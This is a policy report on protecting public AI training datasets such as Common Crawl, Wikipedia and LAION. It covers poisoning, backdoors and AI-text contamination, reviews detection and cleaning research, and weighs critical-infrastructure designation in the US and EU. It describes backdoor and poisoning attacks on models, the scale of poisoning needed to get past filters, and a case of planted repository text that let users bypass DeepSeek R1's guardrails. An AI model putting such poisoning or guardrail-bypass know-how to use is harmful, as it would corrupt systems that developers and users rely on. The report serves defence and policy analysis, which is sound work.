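AI-text detectors need no cooperation from the company that made the model. They look for statistical patterns common in machine writing, and users choose a threshold that sets the false-positive rate, the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags. The table shows what happens when a detector with a 1% false-positive rate checks a million pages, assuming it catches 90% of AI text.

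| Share of pages with AI text | Human pages discarded | AI pages discarded | AI share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24%, as in August 2026 | 7,600 | 216,000 | 3.1% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,000 | 0.1% |

The filter is a reasonable tradeoff on the recent crawl, where only about 3% of the pages it discards are human-written. On the cleaner collection, more than half are. On an archive from before AI text existed, it would remove only human writing. The number of human documents lost can also be large. Olmo 3's developers had 9.7 billion documents after deduplication. Even if a quarter of those contained AI text, a 1% false positive rate would remove more than 70 million human documents, ten times the number of articles in English Wikipedia.

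*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reports that a single threshold gives very different false-positive rates for different kinds of text. A 1% average could mean a rate of 0.2% for nine tenths of human pages and 8.2% for the other tenth, so a filter that looks harmless overall could remove a disproportionate share of one kind of writing. The best-known case is a test of seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, which Schnell (2026) recounts in *Who Wrote This?*. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written.

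The best commercial detectors now do much better. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts from a standard benchmark. Their true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and a benchmark is easier than the open web. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT's release, but GPTZero's rate rose tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts also counted as detections. Many people now edit with a chatbot, so anyone filtering the web has to decide what to do with mixed pages.

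Small changes to human writing can also make detectors mistake it for AI text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set nine detectors to a 1% false-positive rate and then paraphrased the human documents. The rate rose to between 7% and 20% for five of them. Detectors can also perform very poorly in languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues ran Binoculars, one of their two main detectors, only on English pages because it had caught just 15% of the non-English AI text in a benchmark.

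Detectors are also a poor defence against poisoning because they estimate whether a person or a chatbot wrote a text, not whether it is accurate. They would let through a lie written by a person, and they would also discard accurate articles if a chatbot had drafted them.

### Cleaning with trusted examples

A developer who already suspects poisoning can use known examples to look for more. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, did this with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten categories. They assumed an expert had verified 22 pictures, two clean ones from each category and two poisoned. A neural network trained on a different dataset converted every picture into a list of numbers that placed similar pictures close together. Their program then compared each remaining picture with the 22 and removed it if it was closer, on balance, to the poisoned ones.

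The team first tested attacks that used 500 poisoned pictures to make a model misread one chosen picture. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials. The program found at least 480 of the 500 on average and cut the success rate to 5% or less. It removed 1.5% to 2.0% of the dataset, and between a third and a half of the removed pictures were clean. Models trained with the program were 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points less accurate than those trained without a defence.

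Backdoors were harder to remove. Cleaning reduced the success rates of four backdoor attacks from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. A rival method reduced the rate to 10% or less, but only by discarding so much data that accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to around 50%. On a larger dataset with 200 categories, Han and colleagues' program found only about half of the poisoned pictures, but that was enough to reduce the success rate from 30% to 10%.

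The choice of trusted examples matters more than their number. When Han and colleagues balanced the clean examples across the categories, the program wrongly removed about 200 clean pictures. When they drew the examples at random, it wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200. Someone also has to find the first two poisoned pictures, which may be the hardest part. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned pictures whose labels were correct. Other cleaning methods need only clean examples, but one of them did worse than random selection when just one of 100 supposedly clean pictures was poisoned.

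*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) shows that some poisoning survives defences applied to the data alone, and recommends adding provenance checks and audits of the trained model.

### Inspecting the trained model

A developer can examine a finished model without seeing its training data, which helps when the model was downloaded from someone else. This can also detect backdoors that an attacker planted by altering the model directly. The largest effort of this kind was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its organisers trained many clean and backdoored models, and competing teams built detectors to tell them apart. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

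Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's parameters. It is fast because it doesn't require running the model, but it needs reference models to learn from and works much worse on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that reliably pushes the model towards a particular output. It requires far more computation and assumes the trigger is small and consistent, but it was arguably the more successful approach.

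The programme scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In the final report's trigger-inversion results, a team led by Purdue University scored between 0.90 and 1.00 in every round listed for it, while Indiana University's scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.95. Detectors that worked for pictures often failed for text until their teams reworked them.

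Several teams reached a perfect score of 1.00 for detecting backdoors in language models in 2024, but the test was fairly easy. The triggers and the planted responses were fixed phrases, and the organisers admitted only models in which every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. They later ran the four leading detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors. Performance varied widely, and the worst result was roughly at the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors reduced the typical score by less than 0.05, so the effect differs between kinds of model. An attacker may be satisfied with a backdoor that works only some of the time if thousands of people use the model.

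Detectors can also wrongly flag clean models. A model that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake this shortcut for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans and report that false positives remained a problem throughout the programme. False positives matter more outside a competition, where backdoors may be rarer. About half of the street-sign models in one TrojAI training set were backdoored. If only one in 1,000 models on a download site is backdoored, a detector that catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models will raise about 55 false alarms for every backdoor it finds.

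Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. In the most relevant test for vehicles, one team trained a correction program on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored. The program adjusted a model's internal signals by comparing them with those from 300 reference pictures. In the backdoored models, it left attackers with a 7% success rate and kept accuracy on clean pictures at 96%. A simpler method, which deletes suspicious connections, left a 24% success rate and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%. The correction program had to learn from many backdoored models of the same type, which a carmaker is unlikely to have.

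Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing backdoors is still unsolved, and that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. They call large language models a "security crisis" because the number of possible triggers makes older detection methods impractical. The programme only evaluated models with up to about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### What the 2025 joint guidance recommends

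*AI Data Security*, published in May 2025, is voluntary guidance written jointly by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI in the United States, and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It mainly addresses organisations that use AI, including federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Its ten general practices include tracking provenance, checking hashes, signing every revision of a dataset, encrypting data and restricting access to it.

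The NSA and its partners give different advice for different types of public dataset. The keeper of an image list should attach hashes, recheck the links regularly and certify as far as possible that the list contained nothing malicious at publication, while users should discard any image whose hash doesn't match. Collectors of sites such as Wikipedia should randomise their snapshots or hold them for review. Web crawls have no trusted curator and no original version to hash, as the agencies concede. They suggest relying on agreement between sites, but describe filtering at this scale as "a best-effort endeavor" and advise organisations that can't vet the data themselves not to use web crawls until better safeguards exist.

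Two pieces of the guidance's advice look weak against backdoors. The first is to add clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues' 250-document result, published five months later, suggests that this may not work. The second is to treat a gradual change in a model's performance as probably the result of changing data, and an abrupt change as a sign of an attack. But a backdoored model may show no change until someone uses the trigger.

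### Who can apply each safeguard

| Safeguard | Keeper's part | User's part |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Record hashes at collection and sign each release | Check every download |
| Provenance | Log sources, dates and changes | Record which version trained which model |
| Archives and snapshots | Preserve old versions, randomise or delay new ones | Choose a suitable version |
| Filters and detectors | Remove clearly malicious items, label doubtful ones | Set thresholds to suit the model |
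| Cleaning | Correct the shared copy when users report poison | Search for poison that affects their own model |
| Model inspection | None | Test and repair the finished model |

The keeper's tasks at the top of the table are difficult to do later. If nobody records an image's hash on the day of collection, a user who downloads it two years later has nothing to compare it with. Only someone who kept an early copy can supply the missing hash, as Carlini and colleagues did for the datasets whose original files they still had. A user also can't randomise a Wikipedia dump after its release. The keeper's work benefits everyone who later downloads the dataset, including companies that contribute nothing towards the cost.

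Checks that depend on the model fall to the dataset's users. The maintainer doesn't know which images will matter to a particular sign classifier and can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. A company that cleans its own copy protects only its own customers unless it reports what it found. Public funding for maintainers could therefore pay for hashes, archives and safer snapshots, but it would not cover inspecting finished models.

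## The case for designating public datasets critical infrastructure

The groups that maintain public datasets could do more to protect them, but these groups are small and the work mainly benefits other people. Governments already take some responsibility for systems whose failure would hurt the public, such as power grids and ports, by designating them critical infrastructure. Many of these systems are private. The effect of designation varies widely by country, and in the United States it brings far more help than obligation.

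### What designation means in the United States

In 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks, Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", whose incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. A dataset is a virtual asset, so its form does not rule it out. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives an example of the kind of failure that worries policymakers. In January 2019, a fire at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan threatened a much larger gas network on the coldest day of the year. The governor asked residents to turn down their thermostats, and carmakers temporarily stopped production. The company that owned the station bore only part of the cost.

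The government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, dams, financial services and information technology. Each sector has one or more lead agencies, which assess risks, share threat information, and help owners prepare for and recover from incidents. The Department of Homeland Security leads or co-leads ten sectors, mostly through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which also coordinates the system. The Department of Homeland Security (2021) counted at least 12 changes to the sectors since 1996.

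A dataset could enter this system as part of a new sector, as critical manufacturing did in 2008. It could also enter through a new subsector, like the one the government created for election infrastructure within the government facilities sector in 2017. Or the government could add a single dataset to a list of priority assets without changing the sectors. One such list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, 88 of them in the top category. Assets qualified based on the deaths, economic damage, length of evacuation or harm to national security that losing them would cause. A dataset could realistically qualify only on economic or security grounds.

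The lead-agency system is currently based on National Security Memorandum 22, which President Biden issued in April 2024. The memorandum kept the 16 sectors and ordered a list of "systemically important entities", organisations whose failure could cause cascading harm across the country. According to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, the list helps determine who gets federal risk information and other support first.

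The memorandum's status is uncertain. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of it within 180 days, but a year later the Congressional Research Service could find no published replacement. An update to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that the government had paused the memorandum's implementation and did not expect final guidance before June 2026. That month *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, still described it as the governing framework. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* names two older directives that the president rescinded at about the same time, neither of them Memorandum 22. The memorandum was therefore probably still in force in mid-2026, though largely dormant. *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to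 Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a White House announcement of 26 November, describes a new federal effort that may lead to a replacement.

### What a listed owner gains and owes

Designation mainly brings services and contacts. CISA has offered owners free vulnerability scanning, intrusion monitoring and visits from security advisers. Owners can also report their security weaknesses to the government in confidence. A 2015 law protects companies from some legal liability when they share information about cyber threats, but as of early 2026 Congress had extended it only through that September. Federal sentencing guidelines allow longer sentences for hackers who seriously disrupt critical infrastructure, but these might not deter someone poisoning a dataset, who can legally buy an expired domain without hacking anything.

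Election offices are probably the closest precedent, since many are small public bodies with few security staff. In February 2025 the National Association of Secretaries of State, which represents state officials who oversee elections, praised CISA for its cybersecurity services, its inspections of polling places and its help with incidents. The following month the Trump administration cancelled funding for the centre through which election offices share threat information. It also ended the legal framework that let companies and agencies discuss weaknesses in confidence. Press reports in early 2026 said that the Department of Homeland Security was preparing a substitute. After these changes, the owner of a newly designated dataset may get less help than it would have in 2024.

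Designation imposes few obligations on owners, whose participation is mostly voluntary. A 2022 law requires CISA to make certain operators report serious cyber incidents, but the rule was still a proposal in February 2026. As drafted, it mostly covers organisations above a certain size. Common Crawl is probably too small to be covered unless the government writes special criteria for datasets.

Binding security standards usually require a legal power separate from the designation. The Transportation Security Administration had such a power over pipelines for years but relied on voluntary standards. It issued binding directives only after a ransomware attack in 2021 disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. The American Security Project says lead agencies can set minimum security requirements, which seems too strong for sectors where no statute gives the agency that power.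 Designating a dataset would not by itself oblige its maintainer to publish hashes or delay a snapshot.

### The European Union's two directives

The European Union adopted two directives in December 2022 that impose more duties. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers hazards such as sabotage and natural disasters, and NIS2 covers cybersecurity.

| | US designation | Critical Entities Resilience Directive | NIS2 |
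|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Owners in 16 sectors, mostly by their own choice | Organisations that each member state picks from 11 sectors | Most organisations in 18 sectors with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover |
| Main duties | Few, unless another law applies | Assess risks and take protective measures | Manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers |
| Incident reports | Proposed for certain operators | First report within 24 hours | First warning within 24 hours |

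Under NIS2, national authorities can fine the most important organisations up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Neither directive has a category for training datasets. LAION, with a core team of 21, would fall below the NIS2 size threshold in any case. Some small organisations, such as internet domain registries, are exempt from that threshold and therefore covered, but dataset keepers are not. NIS2 also covers large cloud companies, so European law protects the servers on which a dataset may sit, but it does not require anyone to check whether the pages stored there are deceptive.

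### Proposals for AI and proposals for datasets

The most prominent US proposals concern AI in general. In its August 2026 paper *The Invisible Backbone*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the president to designate AI as its own critical infrastructure sector. The paper divides the sector into model development, computing facilities, specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver AI services. Its definition of model development includes model design, training and the finished model's parameters, but does not mention training data. This is odd, because data poisoning is the first threat the paper describes, and the paper warns that the leading models have "substantially overlapping training data".

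The proposed sector consists of organisations whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. LAION might qualify if it were American. Common Crawl and Wikipedia don't fit easily, because Common Crawl began archiving the web long before modern language models existed and Wikipedia's volunteers write for human readers. A lead agency could therefore help OpenAI or Google clean their copies of the data without having any formal link to the people who publish the original.

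The American Security Project wants a narrower seventeenth sector for AI data centres, to protect them from power failures, sabotage, cyberattacks and military strikes. It cites the Iranian drone attack on three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. This proposal would do almost nothing for datasets, because a data centre can run without interruption and still serve a poisoned model.

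Two other authors come closer to proposing designation. In a memorandum, Hershkovitz explicitly names public datasets, along with model repositories, cloud platforms and government AI systems, as part of the national security attack surface. Hershkovitz recommends exercises to test how analysts behave when an AI's answers are plausible but unreliable, and procedures that assume some poisoning will succeed, but does not recommend a formal listing or a lead agency. Mitchell, in *Data as a Weapon*, a paper for George Mason University's National Security Institute, wants Congress and the executive to treat "critical data infrastructure" as a core security issue. Mitchell counts dataset manipulation among the threats, but much of the concern is with foreign companies that collect Americans' data.

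None of the four recommends that a government designate public training datasets as critical infrastructure. The strongest case for doing so must combine their arguments with the evidence on poisoning.

### The strongest case for listing datasets

The first argument for designation is that language models rely on a small number of data sources. Most of the language models the Mozilla Foundation studied trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many institutions rely on the same model and can all fail in the same way. Shared training data could cause similar failures even among models from different companies.

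Suppose ten hospitals use ten different models, each with a 5% chance of a hidden fault. If the faults arise independently, the chance that five or more models are faulty is about 1 in 16,000. If the faults can come only from one dataset that all ten developers used, and a fault there reaches every model, the chance is 1 in 20. The average number of faulty models is the same in both cases, but when the fault is shared, a hospital that doubts its model's answer can't rely on a neighbour's model to check it, because that model has the same fault. The real risk lies somewhere in between, because developers filter the same source in different ways.

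Developers can't deal with this by reading the data. Suppose the 3.15 billion web documents in the Olmo 3 training mix included 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Someone reading documents at random would have to read about 8.7 million for an even chance of finding one, which would take more than 70 years of full-time work at one document a minute. A program reads much faster, but someone has to tell it what to look for.

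The maintainers of public datasets can't afford much protection, and their users have little incentive to pay for it. Suppose a security team for one dataset would cost $1 million a year and save each of 50 companies $100,000 a year in cleaning and testing. The companies would save $5 million in total, but none would spend $1 million to save $100,000, and each would prefer that the others paid. The Congressional Research Service reports the same free-riding among owners of conventional infrastructure. Free-riding is a standard reason for governments to organise or fund protection.

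Hershkovitz also describes "dormant poisoning," in which an attacker plants a backdoor long before it is useful. Hackers already do something similar in ordinary networks. The American Security Project recounts CISA's finding that a group linked to China had kept access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years. Defenders can eventually remove an intruder from a network, but a poisoned page stays in Common Crawl's archive, and developers return to old crawls, as the Olmo 3 team did.

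This delay is also the best argument against waiting for a proven attack. If a government acts only after a disaster in 2032, it will be too late to create reliable hashes and source records for the crawls of 2027 to 2031, and developers will have to trust those years of data or throw them out.

People may not catch the damage either. Hershkovitz points out that human analysts consult Wikipedia and scientific collections that are also used to train AI systems. An analyst who checks a model's false claim against the article the model learned it from will find the same claim there.

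### Common Crawl and the four criteria

The Department of Homeland Security's 2021 report, which Congress required in that year's defence authorisation act, sets out five questions for judging a proposed sector. It recommends designation if the answer to all five is yes, though it describes the process as a deliberation and not a fixed formula. Americans for Responsible Innovation merges the first two questions, leaving four criteria: the sector must be coherent, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must leave its risks unmanaged, and its members must gain from coordination.

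Common Crawl alone is hardly a sector, but a sector could combine it with Wikipedia's dumps, image lists and road datasets, which all supply examples that models learn from. The boundaries would be awkward to draw because Wikipedia is mainly an encyclopedia, the web pages in Common Crawl belong to millions of other people, and LAION is outside American jurisdiction. Making these datasets a subsector of information technology would be a better fit, because that sector already includes the internet as a key resource.

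There is a governance gap, because the 2025 joint guidance on AI data security is voluntary and no federal agency is specifically responsible for checking public training data. But past decisions show that the governance-gap criterion for designation can be hard to meet. A Department of Homeland Security report suggested evaluating space and the bioeconomy as possible sectors, and the Biden administration added neither in 2024. Officials explained that space was already part of many other sectors and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI's risks are distinctive, and puts training-data poisoning first among those without parallel elsewhere. This answers the objection about the bioeconomy better than the one about space, because training data is also used in many sectors. The gap is mostly the lack of an agency with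 the task and the expertise, since the department could already treat a web archive as part of the information technology sector.

Common Crawl's users could gain a good deal from coordination. Suppose a company finds that 40 domains in an old crawl now belong to one hostile group. At present it can delete those pages from its own copy and keep quiet, since an announcement would alarm its customers. A lead agency could take the report in confidence, then warn Common Crawl and other developers. TildeOpen's removal of the Pravda network's domains suggests that shared lists of hostile domains are useful.

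CISA already funds the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, a public catalogue of known software security flaws that the nonprofit MITRE runs under contract. A similar catalogue of poisoned sources could have an entry for each hostile domain, with the dates on which it was hostile and the datasets that contain it. Such funding can be fragile, however. Press reports in April 2025 suggested that the government was about to stop paying for the vulnerability catalogue, and it renewed the contract after industry and other partners objected.

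Debilitating disruption is the hardest criterion for Common Crawl to meet. If the archive disappeared tomorrow, existing models would go on working, and the largest companies would still have their own copies and crawlers. Researchers and small developers would lose a great deal, but the country would not be crippled. The case therefore depends on corruption of the data, and the 2001 definition refers to "incapacity or destruction", which fits a breached dam better than an archive with 250 bad pages. Supporters could point to the broader definition that CISA has used since 2019 for its list of 55 national critical functions, such as supplying water. It covers functions whose "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would be debilitating.

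For corruption of Common Crawl to be debilitating, poisoned pages would have to pass the filters, keep their effect through the rest of training, and reach models that do important work. The resulting errors would also have to get past the people and systems that check that work. Nobody has documented that whole sequence, and broader wording would not supply the missing evidence. A proposal for a new sector would probably fail for this reason today. A proposal for a subsector or a place on the priority list would have the same problem, because those also depend on serious national consequences.

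A government could run a blind test of whether one corrupted source can cause many AI systems to fail together. Several developers would train large models in their usual way on a private copy of recent web crawls that contained a few hundred harmless backdoor documents. If the same trigger worked in most of the finished models, supporters of designation could argue that such shared failures are possible. They would still have to show that the country could not do without the affected systems.

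## Objections to designation and the alternatives

Opponents of designation can accept the evidence on poisoning and still argue that listing datasets as critical infrastructure is the wrong response. Datasets fail differently from power grids, often have no owner to regulate, and might benefit more from cheaper measures.

### Why a corrupted dataset is unlike a power cut

When a power grid fails, customers lose something that nobody else can supply that day. Data is different because one person's use of a dataset leaves just as much for everyone else, and anyone can copy it endlessly at almost no cost, as Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) explain in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*. Losing an archive therefore does little immediate harm to companies that hold copies. Corruption also takes longer to cause damage, since a poisoned page matters only after a developer has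 trained a model on it and customers have started to rely on that model. Emergency responders would have little to do in the meantime.

This matters more now that CISA is narrowing its work. MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports that the agency's October 2026 strategy concentrates resources on systems whose disruption would have the most severe consequences. A web archive would compete with water plants and hospitals for the agency's staff, and would probably get lower priority.

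Supporters of designation can reply that copying spreads corruption too. Repairing a power line restores service for everyone, but correcting a dataset helps only the people who download it again. Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads of image lists in six months, and a maintainer cannot recall those copies. If a page was already malicious when it was crawled, there is no clean copy to restore.

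Supporters can also cite a 2025 case. According to Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. If the training data was the cause, this is the closest known example of an outsider poisoning a major commercial model through public data. Only DeepSeek could confirm this, by retraining without the text. The effect also fell far short of a national emergency, because it helped users who wanted to bypass the guardrails and did not turn the model against anyone else.

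### Who would carry the duties

Public training data has no single responsible party to regulate. Millions of people own the pages in Common Crawl, Wikipedia's editors are volunteers in many countries, and anyone can publish a filtered version of either collection. A duty on Common Crawl would not bind the developers of FineWeb2, who built a separate dataset from Common Crawl's archive.

Designation could place duties only on the organisation that releases a dataset, and only for the release itself. Common Crawl and the Wikimedia Foundation are legal entities that can sign files and publish hashes, and they would not have to vouch for what strangers wrote. This answers much of the objection for the large collections, but not for the many copies and derived datasets.

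Even modest duties are a heavy burden for small organisations. If compliance needed two full-time staff, they would make up 0.04% of the workforce at a power company with 5,000 employees, but about 11% at Common Crawl, which has about 18. Keepers might respond by releasing less, and volunteers might leave if their hobby involved deadlines and inspections. There is little direct evidence on volunteers, but legal risk seems to discourage openness. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* reports that people commonly cite the threat of litigation to explain why companies and public-interest groups now share less about their training datasets.

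Listing as critical infrastructure is mostly voluntary in the United States, but the Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, a policy essay from early 2024, explains why that may not last. The government designed its infrastructure sectors for sharing information after the September 11 attacks, so it drew them broadly. In 2022 Congress used the same sectors to define who might have to report cyber incidents. An organisation that accepts a listing for the free help could therefore later face new duties under a law written without datasets in mind.

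### A list that already covers a great deal

The Mercatus Center also argues that the existing list of 16 sectors is too long to regulate sensibly. The chemicals sector includes makers of perfume and bookbindings, and the commercial facilities sector includes casinos and 2.1 million office buildings and shopping centres. By CISA's figures, three of the sectors account for more than half of the US economy. The center warns that rules built on such a list would leave officials without clear priorities and companies unsure whether the rules applied to them.

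Supporters could answer that if casinos qualify, so should an archive used to train most of the language models that researchers have been able to check. The Mercatus Center would rather shorten the list. It wants Congress to define a small group of systems that the country cannot do without, following a 2020 proposal from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to study cyber defence. It prefers Congress to the executive because it fears an agency would keep adding entries. The short list that the Biden administration ordered in April 2024 stalled under the next administration, which is another reason to want a statute. A public dataset would be very unlikely to get onto such a short list.

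CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* covers the August 2026 proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation and quotes two former officials who doubt it. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, notes that the space and cloud computing industries, which are also waiting for designation, have made similar arguments. He also predicts a turf war over which agency would lead, because the Departments of Commerce and the Treasury have taken larger roles in AI policy under President Trump. The attempt to create a space sector ran into the same problem because every agency had to agree on who was in charge. Agreement could be even harder for datasets, since a collection of road scenes would also interest the Department of Transportation.

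Jessica Maksimov, a co-author of the proposal, told CyberScoop that CISA is the natural lead because it already manages eight sectors and has experience with problems that cross agencies. The other former official, Bob Kolasky, agrees that CISA is well placed, but warns against modeling a new sector on the existing 16, which function very unevenly. Both officials expect the government to cover the leading AI companies eventually. Their doubts are about procedure, and they were discussing companies, which are easier to list than datasets.

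CISA now has a lighter option than designation in ANCHOR-CI, an advisory framework it set up in July 2026 to replace the confidential forum the government closed in 2025. Edwards (2026) reports in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* that it has four types of councils and an initial two-year term, which the secretary of homeland security may extend. Hayden says it lets CISA call meetings on new threats quickly and lets the agency's director add individual companies to existing sectors. If that power extends to nonprofits, the director could add Common Crawl to the information technology sector without creating a new sector. The framework's weakness is its short term, since poison planted in 2026 may not surface until after the framework expires.

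### What each lighter measure would fix

Public datasets can fail in three ways: AI output can fill them, someone can poison them, or they can disappear or close. No single measure deals with all three.

| Measure | AI contamination | Poisoning | Disappearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and staff for keepers | Helps with labelling and filtering | Pays for hashes and delayed snapshots | Strong protection |
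| Signed public mirrors | Preserve old, cleaner data | Reveal changes made after signing | Strong protection |
| Reporting channel | Little effect | Limits the spread after discovery | None |
| Dataset reporting by developers | Could reveal the synthetic share | Helps trace the source | None |
| Customer checks by data vendors | None | Almost none | None |
| Developers' security duties | Cover feedback within one system | Protect that developer's customers | None |

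### Money, mirrors and warnings

Funding is the most direct way to get done the work that only a dataset's keeper can do. Open Future's *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (2025) makes stronger data stewards and custodians one of its six priorities, including intermediary institutions that help people share data under ethical rules. *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024) proposes that communities govern training datasets as a commons, a shared resource with rules that stop companies from capturing its value. This partly answers the complaint that datasets have no owner, because a community can set and enforce rules without one. The GovLab's *Data Commons for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 60 such arrangements in more than 20 countries, so the idea is workable on some scale. But a commons open to contributors is also open to attackers, so it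 still needs paid staff to check contributions.

The government has a similar problem with free software, which small teams maintain and large companies use. In MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense*, the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, described the open-source community as one "I'm particularly worried about" now that AI finds software flaws so quickly. A grant programme could cover the maintainers of both datasets and free software. But a government can cut a grant more easily than it can repeal a law, as the threat to the software vulnerability catalogue showed in 2025.

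Mirrors are complete copies that separate institutions keep and sign. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that AI companies store their training data in several places and regularly recompute the hashes, and the same practice would suit public data. Suppose three libraries in different countries hold the same crawl, and each has a 2% chance per year of an intruder altering its copy unnoticed. A user who trusts a file only when at least two libraries agree would be exposed only if intruders made identical changes to at least two copies. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of intruders altering at least two copies in any way is about 1 in 850 per year. But mirrors would not protect users from a page that was poisoned before the libraries copied it.

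Mirrors also make removal harder, because a mirror that refuses all changes to prevent tampering also blocks legitimate corrections. When LAION withdrew 2,236 links to suspected child abuse material, such a mirror would have kept serving them. Mirrors therefore need a signed list of deletions that every library applies, with a public reason for each entry where the law allows one.

A reporting channel would carry warnings about hostile pages. Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to establish a centre where leading AI developers and national security agencies exchange threat information. Their summary does not mention the organisations that maintain public datasets. A company could report hostile domains to the centre, and public archives would still distribute those pages to universities and start-ups outside it. Adding Common Crawl, Wikimedia and LAION would be cheap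 and would probably help small developers more than anything else in the plan. The channel would not help against poison that nobody has found, and companies may withhold reports that embarrass them.

### Fifteen ways to govern data

Hausenloy and colleagues review 15 ways for governments to regulate AI through its data. They note that ten have already been used or studied to some extent. The ten include watermarks on AI output, a duty on web scrapers to record their sources, and volunteers who sort data by safety, as the public has sorted pictures of galaxies for the Galaxy Zoo project since 2007. The other five are canary tokens, mandatory filtering, reporting of datasets, better security for datasets, and checks by data vendors on their customers.

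The paper mainly aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of powerful models, so only some of these measures protect public datasets. Watermarks help with AI contamination, and source records help investigators trace poison. None of the 15 measures would keep a public dataset from disappearing. Requiring licences or background checks for access to dangerous datasets, which is one of the 15, would deliberately close some public datasets.

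A canary token is a random string that an author hides in a page of hazardous material and registers with a regulator. Developers would have to search their data for registered strings and drop any page that contained one. But anyone who recognised a token could paste it into accurate pages, and developers would have to discard those too.

Mandatory filtering would make developers run programs that remove harmful material, including poison, before training. Banerjee and Aarne calculate its effect for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If 250 poisoned documents are normally enough and a filter catches 99.9% of them, the attacker needs about 250,000, or only 0.00029% of the data. That would stop a lone vandal but might not stop a state, given that the Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. However, so many poisoned documents would be easier to notice.

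Under the reporting proposal, developers of models above a certain size would give a government auditor details of their datasets, including sources, composition and filtering methods. The auditor could then see how many major models depend on the same archive, the fact supporters of designation most need. The auditor could also learn how much of the training data is synthetic, which outsiders currently have to guess. The European Union has taken a smaller step. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

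Customer checks would oblige data vendors to verify who buys large or sensitive datasets, as banks verify account holders. They protect against dangerous buyers, but not against suppliers who poison the data. It would help if, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest, developers scrutinised bought data more closely and vendors kept records of everyone who had handled it. Neither customer checks nor these measures apply to a public archive that anyone can download without an account.

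### Developers' duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates the developer of the finished system. The European Commission's *Article 15* applies to high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit, policing and medical devices. It requires security measures that include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The same duty covers poisoned pre-trained components, so a company that builds on a downloaded model can't simply blame its supplier.

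Article 15 also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This feedback resembles the loop behind model collapse, but the rule covers only a system's own output, not the AI text that a crawler collects from the rest of the web. A separate article requires AI companies to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way. Legal 500 reports that this duty took effect in August 2026 and that older systems had until 2 December to comply. AI pages should be easier to filter out when publishers leave these marks in place.

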